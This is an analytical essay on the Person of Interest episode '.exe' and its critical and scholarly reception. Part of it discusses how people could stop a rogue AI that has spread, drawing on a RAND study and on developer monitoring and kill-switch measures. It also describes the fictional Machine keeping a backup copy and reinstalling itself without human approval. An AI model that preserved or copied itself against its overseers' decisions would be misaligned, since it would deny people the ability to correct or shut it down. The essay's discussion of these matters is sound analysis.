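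The Machine keeps a copy of itself too, so the contrast is less clear than it first appears. The copy finishes the job Finch started, and people have to send it to the satellite, so it isn't simply a way to escape the virus. But it later installs itself in the subway station without asking anyone whether there should be a Machine again. Under Soares and colleagues' fourth condition, Finch or somebody else should have made that decision.

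### Stopping an AI that has spread

The password lets Finch choose when to stop the two AIs, but not how much else stops with them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can be far more selective. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job using the company's models across its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, whereas ICE-9 does nothing unless Finch survives long enough to speak the password.

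A switch like this works only if the model stays on computers that the company controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, lists keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them. By the time of ".exe", Samaritan has spread far beyond the building where Finch finds it, and nobody can cut it off by stopping a few computing jobs.

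Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined this harder problem for the American research organisation RAND. He considered what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe.

His most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, the walls of large data centres might protect the computers inside while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

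Shutting down the internet would avoid that danger, but it would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and much else that people depend on, and it might hurt them more than the AI. One method is to disable the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would leave many other routes open. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

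Of the options Vermeer considers, ICE-9 most resembles what he calls a hunter/killer AI, a specialised program that would spread from system to system and remove the rogue AI wherever it found it. He thinks this would damage infrastructure less than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and that AI tools are relatively more likely to work, but they remain highly speculative. A hunter/killer would have to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI while staying under human control or sharing human aims, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. ICE-9 spreads like a hunter/killer but avoids this conflict by being a fairly simple virus. The tradeoff is collateral damage, since it harms the world's networks in much the same way as an internet shutdown.

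Vermeer also says the nuclear option must do more harm to the AI than to people's ability to keep fighting it, and the same condition applies to ICE-9. If the AI can restore itself from a backup, people may have wrecked their own computers and communications when they need them most. Samaritan has such a backup in the vault, and Finch releases the virus without having dealt with it.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop such an AI reliably, so governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. Finch has no such plan and no government he can trust. In the end, his team needs something close to a hunter/killer as well as the virus, because only the Machine's copy can reach Samaritan on the satellite. Nobody on the ground can switch that copy off, so the team has to trust it to behave as the Machine did when it left the password to Finch.

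## How critics, scholars and the makers have understood the episode

Most reviewers in June 2016 accepted that Finch had to release the virus, but they disagreed about whether the series had left enough time to make the decision matter.

### Making ".exe"

The fifth and last season has only 13 episodes, while earlier seasons had more than twenty. Several of the 13 are self-contained cases, which Adams says CBS effectively forced on the producers. The series ended even though its ratings were still good. TVLine reports that Les Moonves, who then ran CBS, said in 2016 that the network only broke even on the series because it had to split the profits with Warner Bros.

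Greg Plageman, an executive producer alongside Nolan, wrote ".exe" with Erik Mountain and directed it, his first time directing. In TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on Greg Plageman’s Alternate Reality-Themed Directorial Debut (VIDEO)*, he says the producers had talked about the episode "for a really long time" and that Nolan had wanted him to direct two seasons earlier. He lost his voice when he arrived in New York, and on the first day he shouted "cut" before "action". Because of budget cuts, the other directors each had one less day to shoot. Plageman got an extra day and doubts he could have made the episode without it.

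He had also hoped to bring back more characters, including Kara Stanton and Mark Snow from Reese's years in the CIA, but the actors' schedules ruled some of this out. Carter is alive in Fusco's simulation but never appears. Because scheduling partly determined who could return, the absences are weak evidence of what the Machine meant to show Finch. Plageman gave a more helpful description of the idea in May 2016, when he said the fun lay in working out what the world would look like if Samaritan had become more dominant. This supports the view that all five simulations show life under Samaritan.

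About 6.27 million people watched the episode on the night it aired, and recordings watched within a week brought the total to 8.75 million. It was the most watched programme on CBS that evening. The series had once been much more popular, and was the fifth most watched show in America in the 2012–2013 season, according to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025).

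### A victory too quickly won?

IGN's Matt Fowler gave the episode 9 out of 10 and called it "a tremendous penultimate chapter". He liked the combination of the simulated lives and the last fifteen minutes. Ferguson gave it a B+ in The A.V. Club. She thinks plenty of other episodes are better, but that this one gains from its place in the series, which lets it restate what the team stands for. She had feared a straight copy of *It's a Wonderful Life*, the 1946 film in which an angel shows a despairing man how much worse his town would be without him. She was glad that the simulations were harder to interpret than the film's alternate world.

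Alan Sepinwall, reviewing the episode for Uproxx, was the least satisfied. Samaritan had been overwhelmingly powerful for several seasons, and he thought Finch's victory over it was rushed and too easy. The Machine's sacrifice also moved him less than he expected, even though the Machine has to nudge its creator into killing it.

Sepinwall tentatively suggests that the short season explains the lack of build-up. Until recently he hadn't thought the 13-episode limit did much harm, but here he thinks it forced the writers to squeeze too much into one hour. He contrasts this with Carter's defeat of HR, which the series spent far longer building up to. He enjoyed seeing the old characters again, but found the simulated lives a distraction at this point, because each was too brief and together they took up time the main story needed.

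Adams also thinks the Machine had more gravitas when it communicated through figures on a screen and coded phone calls than it does when it talks like Root. He was glad to keep Amy Acker, who plays Root, but her voice still disconcerted him every time.

Surette also found the simulations too quick to have much emotional effect, and would have given them their own episode in a season about ten episodes longer. (He disclosed that CBS owned TV Guide's website, where he wrote this.) A separate episode would have fixed the pacing but weakened the story somewhat, because the simulations would only have shown an alternate history. They would no longer have interrupted Finch's decisions, including the one about Reese's rescue, so viewers would have had less reason to ask whether the Machine was manipulating him.

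I think the criticism that the victory was too easy is mostly unfair after the finale, which none of these reviewers had seen and in which Samaritan still has a copy in a bank vault. Adams correctly suspected that the victory wasn't complete. But he also pointed out that even a victory completed in the finale would have taken only three episodes, after two seasons in which the team did little but lose, so I think it's fair to call it rushed.

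The critics also disagreed about Fusco's missing-persons investigation. Sepinwall calls it underwhelming and thinks the writers should have dropped the story or finished it sooner. Ferguson doesn't find it gripping either, but she thinks it is useful in this episode because it puts Fusco in the dirt of Samaritan's operation while his friends walk around its shiny headquarters. Ferguson's view is more convincing, because without the bodies in the tunnel, viewers would have little but Travers's word for the harm Samaritan does to get its good results.

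The critic Abigail Nussbaum makes a more serious objection in *This Is the Next World*, a PopMatters essay on the whole series. She doesn't name ".exe", but she finds its central event, the virus that destroys both AIs, "more than a little pat". The ending seems to her like an attempt to return the world to what it was before the AIs, which she thinks is impossible after so much change.

Nussbaum is more interested in something Root tells Finch two episodes before ".exe". Root says that to predict people, the Machine has to know them so well that they exist inside it as simulations, including dead people such as Ingram and Carter. Nussbaum doesn't apply this to the ICE-9 virus, but if Root is right, the virus would also destroy whatever is left of the dead, which would make losing the Machine considerably worse.

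### What the makers said about AI

Nolan's view of AI gives Nussbaum some support. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, a fourth-season interview, he objects to the idea that AI will arrive as a single thing in a single event. He compares it to life on Earth, "an explosion of different forms", and says he likes a world in which intelligence "begins to emerge in quiet places". If he is right, destroying two AIs would only make room for others, as Greer warned.

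Plageman says in the same interview that nobody knows whether an AI would have a sense of morality, so the series has one AI that does and one that may not. He also looks forward to finding out what the Machine will have to do "to ensure its own survival". In ".exe", the Machine lets Finch destroy it, though it has arranged for a copy.

In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, Plageman compared the development of AI to the Manhattan Project and the race to get the atomic bomb first. He was speaking at San Diego Comic-Con to Maass, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. The difference, he said, was that states now had competition from young Silicon Valley billionaires who were buying up AI companies. He worried that someone would build an AI without any regard for people.

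The comparison works well for the race between the Machine and Samaritan, but it makes the ending less reassuring, because destroying both systems, like dismantling a bomb, doesn't erase the knowledge of how to build another.

Nolan told BuzzFeed in 2014 that he was "pretty confident" of seeing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly as capable as a person, within ten years. Semafor wrote in May 2025 that this had sounded bizarre to most people but "now seems about right". Taken literally, his forecast was too early by most definitions of AGI, since the ten years ended in 2024, but he was much closer than the people who thought it bizarre.

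Nolan sought out Elon Musk and two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and credits them and his writers with the technical details that now look prophetic. He doesn't take credit for prophecy, saying the pieces "were right there if you cared to look at them". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro also recorded a discussion with Nolan and Plageman for the third-season DVD (Omohundro, 2014, *Person of Interest DVD*). Omohundro is best known for arguing, much as Russell does with his coffee example, that almost any AI with a goal will try to protect itself.

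Nolan got the idea for the series while co-writing *The Dark Knight*, in which Batman hunts the Joker with a surveillance system built on the city's phones. He realised that only neural networks could process so much data. In the film, an ally of Batman's objects that the system is too much power for one person, and it is destroyed after they use it. Semafor doesn't make the connection, but the series ends much as the film does, with a man who distrusts a surveillance machine using it one last time before it is gone, though by then the machine has become a person.

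After the finale, Nolan similarly told TV Insider that if the arc of the series belongs to anyone, "it belongs to the Machine", which learns to use its powers gracefully. On this account, the password scene, where the Machine holds back, is close to the high point of the story. He also said that the writers wanted the last hour to be more emotional and less cerebral than usual, which lends some support to Nussbaum's view that the ending favours sentiment over ideas.

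The makers' fears extended beyond superintelligence. Gizmodo Australia reports that, while promoting the final season, they called Facebook the real villain of the series. In 2024 Nolan said he feared people misusing AI or being misled by it more than he feared robots. Finch's virus does not address that worry, because the people would remain after it destroyed the superintelligences.

### What scholars made of the series

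Scholars have written more about surveillance in *Person of Interest* than about Finch's decision to destroy both superintelligences. Grondin and Hogue (2023), in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, use the Machine to assess how the series treats algorithms that act on their own. They are disappointed that the series, in their view, adds to the hype about big data as a cure for everything and makes surveillance seem ordinary. They argue that it could have helped viewers think about the politics of algorithmic surveillance, but is too uncritical of AI's ability to detect threats.

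Their abstract discusses the series as a whole and names no episode. Still, ".exe" is a good example of what bothers them, because Finch argues about what the simulations mean but not about whether they are right. The episode destroys both surveillance systems, but it presents the Machine's destruction as an unavoidable loss, and nobody suggests that the Machine's predictions were ever the problem.

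MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* comes closest to discussing ".exe". The essayist had earlier argued that the series was uneasy about surveillance, but reconsidered after watching the fifth season. The season opens with Samaritan in control and the heroes reclassified as threats, which the essayist finds properly disturbing. In the essayist's view, later episodes make automated security seem kind again, first by giving the Machine a woman's voice and then by making its routines sentimental. The essayist writes "Ugh!" about the Machine spending "the last two episodes" as Root, teaching people about noble sacrifice.

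The essay doesn't name the two episodes, but they are ".exe" and "return 0". Its wider argument, which draws on the scholar Rebecca Adelman, concerns female agents in recent counter-terrorism dramas who weep over what they have done. It holds that their tears help the practice continue, because the audience feels bad alongside them without objecting to the acts themselves.

This account of ".exe" is a little unfair, because the Machine spends much of the episode showing Finch evidence, and the episode ends with him destroying it. But the finale supports the essayist's case. Viewers grieve for a surveillance system, and a week later in the story it is watching everyone in New York again. Sepinwall and the essayist want very different things from television, but both think that Root's voice harmed the Machine.

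In *Tales from the cyborg society*, an article in the media studies journal NECSUS, Trapero-Llobera (2020) compares the series with two other television shows and a video game, drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault's work on how power shapes people. She treats Samaritan as a picture of totalitarian rule and the Machine as a projection of Finch. In her reading, he raises the Machine like a child and fills it with his own memories until it becomes his alter ego. She never discusses ".exe", and she dates the series 2011 to 2015, which leaves out the year of the final season.

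Her reading raises a problem for the episode, though, because if the Machine largely reflects Finch's own values, its agreement that it should die is less independent than it looks.

Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016), in *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction*, also write about the series in general, using the sociologist Frank Furedi's work on the politics of fear.

### How people remember it now

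The series' reputation has grown as AI has advanced. Nolan, who co-wrote *Interstellar* and co-created *Westworld*, told Semafor that people talk to him about *Person of Interest* "more than almost anything I've done". Motamayor (2026), in SlashFilm's anniversary piece *15 Years Ago Today*, calls it one of the best science-fiction shows of the 2010s and describes its ideas about AI as "prescient". The Spanish blogger Wicho (2026), who finally watched the whole series on Netflix that summer, writes in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites* that its moral questions are more relevant now than when it began.

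All of this is good evidence that people remember the series when they talk about AI, but we can learn much less from it about ".exe". Semafor's examples of what the show got right are an AI that understands speech, a gunfight over graphics chips and a rival AI's theft of generators. In describing the ending, Semafor says Reese gives his life to save the Machine but doesn't mention the virus.

Semafor reports that *Westworld* has influenced AI research. Nolan says some people working on AI have told him they are basing ideas on how the show's robots become conscious, through traces of memories that their makers thought they had erased. The nearest equivalent for *Person of Interest* comes from two of its actors. Sarah Shahi, who plays Shaw, told Maass that she had become more aware of surveillance, and Acker told him that she now hesitated when her phone requested her location. Both were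 talking about privacy, and they spoke well before the episode in which Finch releases the virus.

None of these critics, scholars or researchers reports that ".exe" changed their own or anyone else's mind about AI. Only the MediaCommons essayist clearly changed their mind, and that was about the series, which they liked less by the end.
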